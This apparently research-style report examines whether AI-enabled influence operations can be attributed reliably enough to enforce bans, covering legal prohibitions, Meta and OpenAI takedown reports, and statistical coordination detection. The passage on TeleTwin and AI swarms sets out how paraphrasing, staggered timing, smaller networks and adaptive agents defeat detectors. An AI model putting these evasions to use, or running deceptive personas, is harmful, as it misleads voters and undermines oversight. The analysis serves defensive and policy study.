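# Can AI-enabled influence operations be attributed reliably enough to enforce prohibitions?

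## What investigators would have to prove

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or political decisions that hides who is behind it. Governments run such operations against their rivals, and parties, companies and hired contractors run them too. An operation is AI-enabled when its operators use generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) for any part of the work, such as writing posts, making personas, translating or automating accounts. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, the US Department of Justice disrupted a Kremlin-backed network on X in July 2024 in which "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott" were AI-generated personas posing as ordinary Americans with pro-Russian opinions. Operators now use these tools for planning too. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion,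 and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have drafted the doctrine for their campaigns with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Many rules already forbid some AI-enabled influence operations, and European governments are considering a treaty. But a ban can be enforced only if someone can show who broke it. This requires attribution, a reasoned finding about who carried out, ordered or paid for an operation. How reliable the finding must be depends on what the rule forbids, whom it binds and what happens to the party blamed.

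### Covert operations, open propaganda and ordinary users

Concealment separates influence operations from other political persuasion. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing "the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses a looser test, which includes efforts that rely only partly on covert activity. A state broadcaster that publishes under its own logo is therefore engaged in open propaganda, even if its stories are false. If it also pays for a few hundred fake accounts to share those stories, it is running an influence operation.

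Lobbying works the same way. A foreign government can openly try to change political decisions by hiring a lobbying firm that registers it as a client. If the firm invents a citizens' group to make the client's case, the lobbying becomes deceptive and falls under the prohibition.

Ordinary people who write with AI are harder to distinguish from an influence operation, because their posts can look exactly like the operation's. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably Chinese, whose operators joined an American argument about data centres while hiding their identities and motives. Plenty of Americans object to data centres, and some have probably used a chatbot to help write their comments. A comment from the network could match a resident's word for word, and the only difference would be who wrote it, which the text does not show.

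### The attribution ladder

Tracing a suspicious post to a responsible government involves six steps: content, accounts, place, operators, organisation and state. The invented case of the Harbour network illustrates what each step requires. A coastal country is about to vote on whether an ally may build a naval base there. Over six weeks, 200 accounts on one social platform, ostensibly run by fishermen, parents and shopkeepers, post against the base. Journalists suspect a rival state is behind them.

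Investigators can start by checking whether the posts are machine-made. The evidence might be a high score from a detection program, a watermark in an image, or a line of chatbot boilerplate that someone forgot to delete. Even all of this together would show only how somebody produced the posts. A real fisherman who dislikes writing could have used the same chatbot to write his.

The platform then examines the accounts and finds that 180 of the 200 signed up within two days, share a handful of recovery phone numbers and post in shifts. That is good evidence that one group runs them. The group could still be a local campaign pretending to be larger than it is, which probably breaks the platform's rules but involves no foreign power.

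Internet addresses, payment cards, working hours and the language of the operators' prompts can all point to a country, but they can also mislead. A VPN, for example, makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. OpenAI (2026) reports banning a group of accounts whose users prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and repeatedly used terms typical of people associated with China's public security system. It concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China", which is a claim about location, although the terms also hint at who employed the users. Operators may also be in a different country from the one claimed by the organization they promote. The Russian accounts that OpenAI banned in August 2026 were promoting an "expert community" that describes itself as Israeli.

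Investigators can usually name the operators only if someone makes a mistake, such as reusing a private email address at registration or logging in once from home. In the Harbour case, such a mistake leads to two freelancers in the rival state's capital. Freelancers have many customers, so identifying these two does not prove who they were working for.

Invoices or chat logs might show that the two were working for a marketing firm that had a contract for the Harbour posts. That would identify the organisation, but investigators would still have to find out who its client was. The rival state's defence ministry has an obvious motive, and so does a fishing company that would lose its berths to the base. If the ministry is the client, the firm is a proxy, meaning a contractor, front organisation or freelancer who acts for a state or other client and hides that client's role.

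At the top, investigators need evidence that ties the work to a government, such as a payment from a state budget or an official's approval of the plan. Under the International Court of Justice's "effective control" test, however, a private group's acts count as a state's own only if the state directed them. A ministry that pays the firm a yearly retainer but has never heard of the Harbour posts may not meet that test. The EU alleges a stronger link in the case of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the "Doppelgänger" campaign of cloned news sites. Martin (2026) reports in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that, according to the EU, the agency's major interference operations need sign-off from Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in Russia's presidential administration.

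Each step adds doubt. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure of each of the six steps, assuming the earlier steps hold, should be only about 53 per cent sure of the whole chain (0.9 multiplied by itself six times). A single good document, such as a contract with a list of accounts attached, can reduce the number of steps that need separate proof. Other documents leave the earlier steps unproven. Files leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology firm, described a system of AI personas and a dossier on 117 members of the US Congress, according to The Regulatory Review. A description of a system does not by itself prove that a particular account belongs to it.

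It also matters who holds the evidence. The platform has the phone numbers, the AI company has the prompts, and an intelligence agency may have the official's telephone call. Pamment and Smith's framework, written for two European research centres on hostile influence, therefore distinguishes types of evidence by how accessible they are. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* reports that Google, Facebook and Twitter had announced over 350 takedowns since 2018, usually with a statement of who was to blame, and that Pamment and Smith called the attribution of such operations dysfunctional.

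### The prohibitions that exist

Company rules are the easiest to enforce because they require less proof of who is behind an operation. Meta forbids "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", in which networks of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. It can establish a breach from evidence about the accounts, without knowing which government, if any, is paying. AI companies also have usage policies. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks for violating its policies since February 2024. These rules bind only the company's users. No AI company monitors the prompts of an operator who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines.

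The EU places some legal duties on companies. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks such as information manipulation every year, and the AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. The Regulatory Review argues that the United States has no comparable framework. Federal prosecutors work case by case, using sanctions law, money-laundering statutes and foreign-agent registration law.

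Criminal offences apply to individuals. To prove the British offence in the *National Security Act 2023*, investigators would have to show that a person engaged in prohibited conduct, that there was a link to a foreign power, and that the person intended an "interference effect" or was reckless about causing one. Such effects include interfering with how people take part in an election or referendum. Prohibited conduct includes coercion and misrepresentation. Misrepresenting one's identity or purpose counts, as does presenting true information misleadingly, so using a false persona could meet the conduct requirement. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the offence extends to conduct abroad.

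Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, the defendant's link to the foreign power can run indirectly through one or more companies. It is enough that the foreign power gave money or other assistance for the conduct. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew of the link or reasonably ought to have known. Alternatively, they can show that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign power, which they need not identify. A British court could therefore convict one of the Harbour freelancers without finding that any particular state was responsible. Prosecutors would still need a named person and evidence of what that person knew or intended.

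Another statute, which the law firm Baker McKenzie dates to 8 July 2026, lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in foreign-power threat activity. The government's factsheet on the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* compares this to banning terrorist groups. Supporting or assisting a designated body is an offence. Much of the attribution therefore happens earlier, when the minister decides once about the organisation, and later cases can concentrate on who helped it.

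EU sanctions for destabilising activities can reach people who are unlikely to appear before a European court. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) covers anyone responsible for, supporting, involved in or benefiting from certain actions "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation", including the use of information manipulation and interference. Those listed face a travel ban and an asset freeze. EU citizens and companies may not make funds or other economic resources available to them, as The Brussels Times explains in *EU strikes at Russian propaganda tools with sanctions against hybrid operations* (2026). On paper, the regime requires the top rung, attribution to a government, though only for Russia. Once the Council has attributed the actions to the Russian government, it can list people who played only a small part in them.

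The latest round of sanctions shows that they can reach low-level employees. In November 2026 the Council listed 30 individuals and one entity under the regime, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026). FIMI, foreign information manipulation and interference, is the EU's term for hostile foreign influence activity. The entity was the Social Design Agency, and 24 of the individuals were its staff, including caricaturists and a system administrator, Martin reports. The others included television hosts and a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The listing criteria do not require concealment, so these sanctions can also reach people who speak under their own names.

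No treaty specifically bans AI-enabled influence operations. International law has no specific rule against election interference either, according to Wheatley in *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation*. The nearest thing to a treaty is a proposal at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its expert committee studied the feasibility of a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), including criminal-law options (Council of Europe, 2026). At a meeting in Chişinău on 14–15 May 2026, foreign ministers then asked the Secretary General for proposals on negotiating an instrument, possibly a framework convention, as Kanstinger (2026) records in *Committee of Ministers Give Green Light to CoE Action on Information Manipulation*. States would still have to agree on a text and a way to check each other's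 compliance.

### Deception without coercion

For now, a state that wants to accuse another of breaking international law has to rely mainly on the customary rule against intervention. The rule binds only states and forbids them to use coercion to interfere in matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. Neither treaty law nor custom defines it, according to the entry on Denmark in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national positions.

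Suppose the investigators of the Harbour network have the strongest evidence of attribution, the defence ministry's written order for the posts. Whether the rival state coerced anyone would still depend on what counts as coercion. On one reading, a state coerces another by making a demand and threatening harm if it refuses, as in extortion. The Harbour network demanded nothing. On another reading, a state coerces another by taking away its control over a decision, whether or not the victim notices. Falsifying the vote count would qualify. The Harbour posts fit this reading badly, because voters read them, believe them or not, and cast ballots that officials count correctly. The answer might change if the same 200 accounts had told people in the harbour district that the vote was a day later than it was. Some residents would then have lost their vote, which is much closer to a loss of control.

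CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a page from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, excludes mere persuasion and propaganda from the rule. Wheatley (2020), by contrast, argues in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* that disinformation campaigns intended to manipulate a population's views or to paralyse policy are coercive and therefore unlawful. His reading would cover the Harbour network, but it would be hard to apply in practice. Several governments consider the scale or severity of an interference when deciding whether it is coercive, and the effect of a disinformation campaign is hard to measure. DiResta treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns shift public opinion at all. An investigator could know exactly who ordered the posts and still have no evidence of whether they shifted public opinion. Some governments,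 including Germany's and New Zealand's, also require an intention to coerce.

Better forensics will not close this legal gap. An international ban would better cover operations like Harbour if it prohibited the deception itself, as the British offence does, instead of relying on a disputed meaning of coercion.

### What can follow a finding

The mildest response is for a platform or AI company to close the accounts. If 5 per cent of closures are mistakes, a platform that closes 1,000 accounts wrongs 50 people, but most of the harm can be undone because those users can appeal and get their accounts back.

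Publicly naming a culprit is harder to undo. A government that blames the wrong state damages relations with that state and makes its own next accusation easier to dismiss. If the operation was a false flag, designed to make investigators blame someone else, the government may also have done what the real culprit wanted.

Sanctions can freeze a person's bank account for years, although those listed can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Prosecution can end in prison, so a criminal court needs far more certainty than a platform does, and needs it about a particular defendant. A finding that the Harbour posts came from the marketing firm would justify closing every account in the network, but not convicting everyone who worked at the firm.

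Countermeasures leave the least room for error. They are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state stop. A state that takes them against the wrong country has itself acted unlawfully, even if it acted in good faith. Countermeasures also require a breach of international law, so they may be unavailable in the Harbour case even with perfect attribution. The victim could still expel diplomats, which is lawful with or without a breach.

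## Account behaviour: platform takedown reports and outside network analysis

Anyone can read what an account posts. The platform can also see which phone its user logs in from, which number they registered, whose card paid for the adverts and who else administers the page, almost none of which is visible to outsiders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in First Draft's *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns* that a disinformation attack is technically correct use of a platform, so it leaves no malware to analyse, and that the technical data that does exist is almost uniquely available to the companies.

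### From one account to a network

Suppose a journalist reports one of the Harbour accounts to the platform, a supposed fisherman who posts against the naval base. An investigator there looks up the account's recovery phone number and finds it on eleven other accounts. Those twelve accounts have logged in from four handsets, and 70 more accounts have used the same handsets. Two of the 70 administer a page for worried parents, and the card that pays for that page's adverts also pays for a page about fishing rights. The investigator has now found a large part of the network without reading any posts.

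Any link between accounts could have an innocent explanation. Families share tablets, and repair shops log in to customers' accounts. Thousands of strangers can use the same VPN address, so a shared payment card is much better evidence. Facebook (2018), now Meta, warned that operators rent commercial servers and hijack innocent people's computers, so finding the owner of the internet address behind a fake account usually isn't enough to identify the operator.

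Platforms often get their first lead from outsiders. In July 2018 the security firm FireEye tipped off Facebook about an Iranian network, and Facebook's investigators then found more accounts. Facebook said it kept watching a network as long as the investigation produced new information and removed it once that stopped, or sooner if an election was close.

Even a solid link between accounts may not identify who runs them. In July 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts. One of the pages had as an administrator a known account of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind much of the abuse Facebook found around the 2016 US election. Facebook still declined to name the IRA as the operator, because genuine political groups had also interacted with IRA content, the IRA's methods were public enough for someone else to copy, and the technical evidence did not support high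 confidence. Facebook's rules allowed it to remove the accounts without identifying who ran them, and it passed its findings to law enforcement.

Operators have since learned to leave fewer links. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes an Iranian network that used proxy addresses and clean devices so that its accounts would have little in common. Another Iranian network gave each of its media brands separate operators and devices. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its personas supposedly lived. Meta caught all three, though it did not disclose which mistakes exposed them.

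### What Meta's totals count

Since 2017, Meta has published takedown reports describing the networks it removes. By August 2026 it had traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. In 2024 the figures were 39, 31 and 11, according to Social Media Today.

These totals count networks by place of origin. Meta calls Russia the most frequent "geographic source" of covert operations, which is a weaker claim than saying the Russian government ran 53 of them. The totals also don't reflect the networks' size. In the August report, one Russian network had 24 accounts and pages and an Israeli one had 1,263, but each counts as one network.

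The totals also leave out every network that Meta missed. If Meta's investigators know Russian methods best, they will find more Russian networks and learn from those how to find others. It is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether China's count is 14 because Chinese operators rarely use Facebook and Instagram, because they hide well, or because fewer people are looking for them.

The same problem affects Meta's main conclusion about AI, which is that behavioural detection "remains effective". Every network in the report used generative AI in some form that Meta could identify, from profile photographs to automated production of text, images and video. One operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI company's programming interface to mass-produce comments that fitted the post above them. Meta draws its conclusion from the fact that it still identified the networks through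 behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis.

This is good evidence that AI-written content does not hide an otherwise careless network, because fake accounts still have to log in from somewhere, however fluent their posts are. But the report could not include networks that behavioural detection missed, so it cannot show how many there were. Information from OpenAI alerted Meta to at least one of the networks in the report, the one behind a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute.

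### How far up the ladder the wording goes

Meta's August report contains nine case studies, plus a chapter on Doppelgänger that names organisations the US Justice Department had already linked to that campaign. The table grades the published wording of each case study against the attribution ladder. Meta's investigators may know more than the company published.

| Origin and audience | Who was behind it, according to Meta | Highest step reached |
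|---|---|---|
| France and Spain; audiences in France and seven African countries | Freelancers, "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals" | Operators, with a probable client |
| Israel; eight countries | "Individuals based in Israel", probably working for several clients | Operators; clients unnamed |
| Iran; five African countries | "Actors in Iran" | Place |
| Russia; Hungary | "Individuals in Russia" | Place |
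| Russia; mainly France (the Burke Institute) | "Actors in Russia" | Place |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; ten countries | "A Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" | One operator |
| Russia; six countries | "Russian individuals", some with suspected past ties to the IRA | Operators; organisation only suspected |
| Iran; mainly Azerbaijan | "Azerbaijani individuals in Iran" | Place, with the operators' nationality |
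| Iran; United States | "Actors in Iran" | Place |

In its nine findings, Meta traces no activity to a government and names no organisation as responsible. In most of them it says it found "links to" the people concerned, without explaining whether those people ran the accounts, paid for them or only had some connection with whoever did. It gives no confidence level for any of the nine.

This caution is easily lost when others repeat the finding. Meta attributed the network that posed as American activists and students to "actors in Iran", but Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) called it an "Iranian regime-linked network". Motive suggests the advocacy group may be right, since few private citizens in Iran have a reason to run 31 Instagram accounts about American politics, but Meta published no evidence of a link to the regime.

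The Bulgarian case shows why motive is a poor guide to who runs a network. In ten countries, the network posted in support of Ukraine's military, raised fears of Russian influence and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. Anyone judging by who benefits would probably have blamed the government in Kyiv, but Meta traced the network to one expatriate. That person may have had a sponsor, though the published finding gives no evidence of one.

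The freelancers in France and Spain ran the pages, bought some of their fake profiles from account farms and placed about $21,400 of adverts. Meta's evidence that their client was Russian includes adverts that appeared at the same time in other known Russian operations. Some people in this position don't know whom they are working for. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions Russian use of "unwitting" freelance social media managers. Meta can close the accounts whether or not the freelancers knew who their client was, but their knowledge could decide a British prosecution.

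As published, these findings justify the removals and would help a prosecutor or sanctions official decide where to look. But attributing an operation to "individuals in Russia" does not establish the link to the Russian government that an EU listing needs.

### Networks linked to Western militaries

Western states run covert networks too, and Meta describes those it catches in much the same terms. Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) attributed a network of 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts to people in the United States. The operators posed as locals in Central Asia and the Middle East, praised the US military and criticised Iran, China and Russia. Some of their profile photographs were probably machine-generated. They posted mostly during business hours on the US east coast, when many people in the regions they claimed to live in would have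 been asleep, and spent about $2,500 on adverts, paid for in dollars and pounds. Meta found links to "individuals associated with the US military", but those links don't establish whether anyone ordered the work.

A senior defence official later acknowledged that the US military had run a covert propaganda campaign to disparage China's Covid vaccine, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The admission does not prove that the Pentagon ordered the particular network that Meta removed in 2022, but it shows how investigators can use evidence that no platform holds to identify who ordered an operation.

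In the French case, too, Facebook linked the network to individuals but did not attribute it to an institution. Gleicher and Agranovich (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, announced that the company had removed 84 Facebook accounts, six pages, nine groups and 14 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as locals, mainly in the Central African Republic and Mali, and had found links to "individuals associated with French military". Researchers at Graphika and Stanford, who published their own study of the network, stressed that Facebook had not attributed it to the French government or military and said they had no evidence of institutional involvement either.

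Facebook removed two Russian networks at the same time as the French one. One of the Russian networks was also active in the Central African Republic, where its operators and the French operators had befriended each other's fake accounts, argued with them and accused them of being fake. Facebook linked the Russian networks to people associated with past Internet Research Agency (IRA) activity, which was about as careful as its wording on the French network.

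By then Facebook had announced the removal of more than 100 networks over three years. The company told the Associated Press, in a story carried by NDTV, that this was the first time it had acted against one tied to individuals associated with a Western government. Western governments may have run fewer such networks, or Facebook may have looked for them less. A state accused on the basis of Meta's totals would certainly suggest that Facebook had looked less.

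### Finding coordination from public data

Researchers outside the platforms don't have phone numbers or device records, so they look for accounts whose public behaviour is too similar to be coincidence. Lists of friends and followers are little help, because covert operators can avoid connecting their accounts openly. Researchers usually build a hidden network instead, as described in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025). They link two accounts whenever both do the same thing, and the link is stronger the more closely their behaviour matches.

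In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compare accounts by the posts they reshare, the hashtags they use and the web links they post. They first give rare items more weight than popular ones. If n of the N accounts in the data posted a link, each use of that link has a weight of ln(1 + N/n). Two accounts that both share an obscure website therefore look more alike than two that share the front page of a national newspaper. They then calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of accounts.

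High similarity can still be accidental, because very active accounts share so many popular items that they inevitably overlap. To allow for this, the researchers simulate 100,000 random pairings in which accounts keep their level of activity and items keep their popularity, and count how often chance produces at least as much similarity as they observed. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74, so a simple cut-off at 0.7 would have flagged both. In the simulations, chance produced at least that much similarity less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier one.

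Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that a platform had already identified, mixed with ordinary accounts that posted about similar topics on similar dates. They scored it by how often it ranked a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, where it usually ranked the ordinary account as more suspicious.

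The test was also easier than real detection. The method only works on accounts with enough activity, which excluded about half of the operations' accounts and most of the ordinary ones. That left two groups of almost equal size, with 4,937 accounts from the operations and 5,035 others. On a real platform, a far smaller share of accounts would belong to an operation, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flags.

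*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) examined 26 operations by measuring how soon one account acts after another on the same item, across seven kinds of action. It scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of an operation and flags few other accounts. The best median score was 0.62, using reposts of the same post, against 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. Even that score relied on giving the method the number of accounts to look for, which a real investigator would not know.

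Iannucci and colleagues also found unusually dense clusters of accounts in nearly every dataset, including those where the cluster was not the operation. A tight knot of accounts in a network diagram is therefore not evidence of a covert campaign by itself, since it may show fans, activists, or people who follow the same news. When they combined all seven kinds of action, the clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts. Even under the most favourable of four definitions of chance, a median of 22 per cent of the accounts in them belonged to the operation.

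How often the operation's signal was strong enough for practical detection depends heavily on how chance is defined. The signal reached that strength in 36 per cent of the datasets under a definition that treats a simultaneous reaction to a viral post as coincidence, and in 84 per cent under one that allows only for the period in which people were using that feature of the platform at all. A government accused on this kind of evidence could reasonably ask what the researchers had counted as chance.

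Small groups are much harder to find. Iannucci and colleagues score every pair of accounts as −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability that chance would produce timing at least as close. Unconnected pairs average zero. For a group of k accounts among n, practical tests can detect that a coordinated group exists once the average score within it exceeds the smaller of √n/(k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1)), a threshold that rises as k shrinks.

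If the 200 Harbour accounts are mixed in with 10,000 others that discuss the vote (n of about 10,000), the threshold is roughly 0.36. At that threshold the typical p is 0.26, compared with 0.37 by chance, so a slight excess of synchrony is enough for detection. For a network of 20 accounts, the threshold is about 5.3 and the typical p would have to be around 0.002. An operator who cuts a network to a tenth of its size can therefore let its accounts act in much closer synchrony before this kind of test detects them. The calculation assumes one uniform group and independent pairs of accounts, which real operations only approximate.

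Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users can overturn a finding. Earlier studies had suggested that different states were coordinating their operations on Twitter, but the statistical evidence disappeared when *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added ordinary accounts as a control, according to Iannucci and colleagues. The choice of control accounts also matters. Randomly chosen users mostly post little, which makes them easy to tell from bots, so *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors against people who post as often as bots but don't coordinate with anyone. It also recommends testing them on events later than those in the training data and on other platforms.

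Researchers can reduce false alarms by keeping only the strongest links between accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes removing weak links, then removing accounts on the edge of the network. With this filtering, researchers also miss more of the real operation.

Investigators can also correctly find that accounts are coordinated without knowing whether they are deceptive. A trade union that asks members to post at noon, for example, will produce a burst of similar messages. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful. On the attribution ladder, public behaviour can often help an investigator identify accounts that act together, but it rarely shows where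 their operators are.

### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Most of these methods were easier to apply when operators copied and pasted. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when a language model writes every message afresh. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. They then inserted campaigns of their own into the data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaigns.

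Each campaign had between five and 20 fake channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and added either one or four posts promoting an invented story. The researchers varied whether the channels copied, paraphrased or translated the story, whether they posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, and whether they included a link. They used the same measure as Silva and colleagues, on which 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

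Detection based on identical text was perfect when channels copied the same text, but its score fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel paraphrased. Detection based on timing scored at least 0.95 when posts were synchronised and at most 0.54 when they were staggered. Detection based on shared links stopped working when the operators left out the link. An operator with a language model can use any of these evasions with no extra effort.

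Comparing meaning worked much better. Software that places English and Russian sentences with similar meanings close together found every campaign that posted its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. It mostly failed when a campaign posted once a day. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would then have found at most one from the campaign.

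The analyst could lower the threshold, but would then accuse many innocent channels. At the threshold needed to find 80 per cent of the channels in the best-disguised quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of innocent channels (the false positive rate). Among 195 real channels and ten fake ones, it would catch eight fakes and wrongly flag about 32 real channels, so only one flag in five would be correct. If the same ten fakes were among 10,000 real channels and the false positive rate held, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,660.

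These errors also affected some political communities more than others. In the quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the detector flagged 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. The exact percentages are unreliable because the groups were small (there were only eight Israeli channels), but the errors probably have a more general cause, which is that channels relaying the same news agencies or state media sound alike. An authority that enforced a ban with such a tool could unintentionally punish one political community more than another.

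Autonomous AI agents could make the problem harder. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Detection generally relies on suspicious similarity between accounts, which such a swarm would avoid. According to *IO Factory* (2026), a study that simulates such campaigns, the swarm's behaviour could look dispersed at the level of each account while remaining coordinated as a system.

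A swarm could also learn from what gets removed. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset built from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, assumes an attacker who watches which posts survive and changes the group's timing, targets and size in response. Coordinated accounts already adapt in similar ways on a smaller scale. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which they adjusted their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

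Some evidence suggests that familiar detection methods may still catch AI-run campaigns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research finding that autonomous agents built on language models can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even without direct human control. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram out of AI agents and found that the agents were much more alike than real channels. The agents reacted to the same news in the same style, and a simple text classifier could usually tell their posts from real ones.

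That helps investigators only while most people still write their own posts. In the simulation, AI also wrote the ordinary posts, which were about 40 times more uniform than those on the real Telegram, and every detector failed. The detector also wrongly flagged the simulated channels that picked up a campaign's story and repeated it in their own words, which on a real platform would belong to people the campaign had persuaded.

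Swarms are still mostly a forecast. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale, and that defenders had a real advantage that would probably not last indefinitely. A swarm still needs accounts, internet addresses and someone to pay for it. As public behaviour becomes less informative, attribution will depend more on records that only the platforms hold.

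### Evidence that outsiders cannot recheck

Meta publishes technical indicators for the networks it removes, such as the web domains they used. Other companies can search for those domains on their own services, and researchers can check that two websites are linked. But outsiders cannot check the log-ins, devices and payments that led Meta to attribute networks to Russia or Bulgaria. Privacy law and investigators' wish to protect their methods are understandable reasons for withholding this evidence, but without it an accused person or a court has very little to test Meta's conclusion against. The August report also gives no false positive rate for the removals.

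The labels on the operations that academics use come from the platforms, so they do not solve this problem. Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest definitions of chance recovered the operations best. They suggest this may be because the platform mainly caught accounts that made no effort to hide their timing. Good results on those accounts show that a method matches the platform's judgement in easy cases, but not that the platform was right or that either would find a careful operator.

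Companies also have commercial interests in what they report. Meta benefits from the conclusion that its defences work, and security vendors sell the ability to find hostile accounts. One vendor, Two Six Technologies, reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their post volume between 2024 and 2026, and infers that they are probably using AI to make better posts rather than more of them. This finding does not obviously serve the company's interests, but readers have to ask the company for the full report.

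Coverage varies between platforms and over time. Telegram moderates little and publishes no takedown data, so a campaign there leaves no official record. In the March edition of its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta promises to report comprehensively on the CIB networks it disrupts, but its reports have become less frequent. Its list shows monthly reports for most of 2020 and 2021, quarterly ones from 2022 and half-yearly ones in 2026. A finding published months after a removal can still support a sanctions listing, but it is of little use to an election authority that has to act before the vote.

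Independent researchers also have poor access to data. According to *IO Factory*, platforms restrict access, the data is fragmented, and important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded. Fragmentation matters because operations rarely stay on one platform. Six of the nine networks in Meta's August case studies were also active on other social platforms. Telegram is silent about takedowns, but it let Antonakaki and Ioannidis collect more than a million public messages through its official interface. They could not get any record from Telegram of which real channels belonged to an operation, so they had to invent their own.

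## Prompts and logs: what AI companies' threat reports establish

The company behind a chatbot may see an influence operation while the operators are still planning and writing, before a social platform sees their accounts log in and post. The company's records can include the operators' prompts, uploaded files, the chatbot's answers, working hours, IP addresses, and sign-up and payment details.

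If one of the freelancers in the Harbour case asked a chatbot for 20 comments against the naval base, each in the voice of a different resident, that request would be better evidence of an influence operation than any of the comments. A real fisherman might want help with one comment, but he would have little reason to ask for 20 in other people's names.

### Matching drafts to public posts

A company can search the internet for text that its chatbot produced. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which disclosed a connection to Rybar.

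Six matches from one batch are very unlikely to be chance, so the six accounts almost certainly drew on the same source, but they may have had different owners. The Rybar user could have posted the tweets, sold them to customers or shared them in a chat group for supporters to copy. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models had not generated.

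The dates in the logs show whether a user had a text before it was published. People often paste published articles into a chatbot to translate or summarise them, so a match between a log and an article doesn't by itself show that the user wrote it. In another OpenAI case, a network defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. On 26 October, a Russian-speaking user edited an article rebutting Rolling Stone's coverage of him, and it appeared online the next day under an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist's name.

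Light editing doesn't necessarily hide a match. Someone in the Rudnev network removed the long dashes from an article, presumably because readers associate them with chatbots, and left the rest almost unchanged.

### What operators reveal about their purpose

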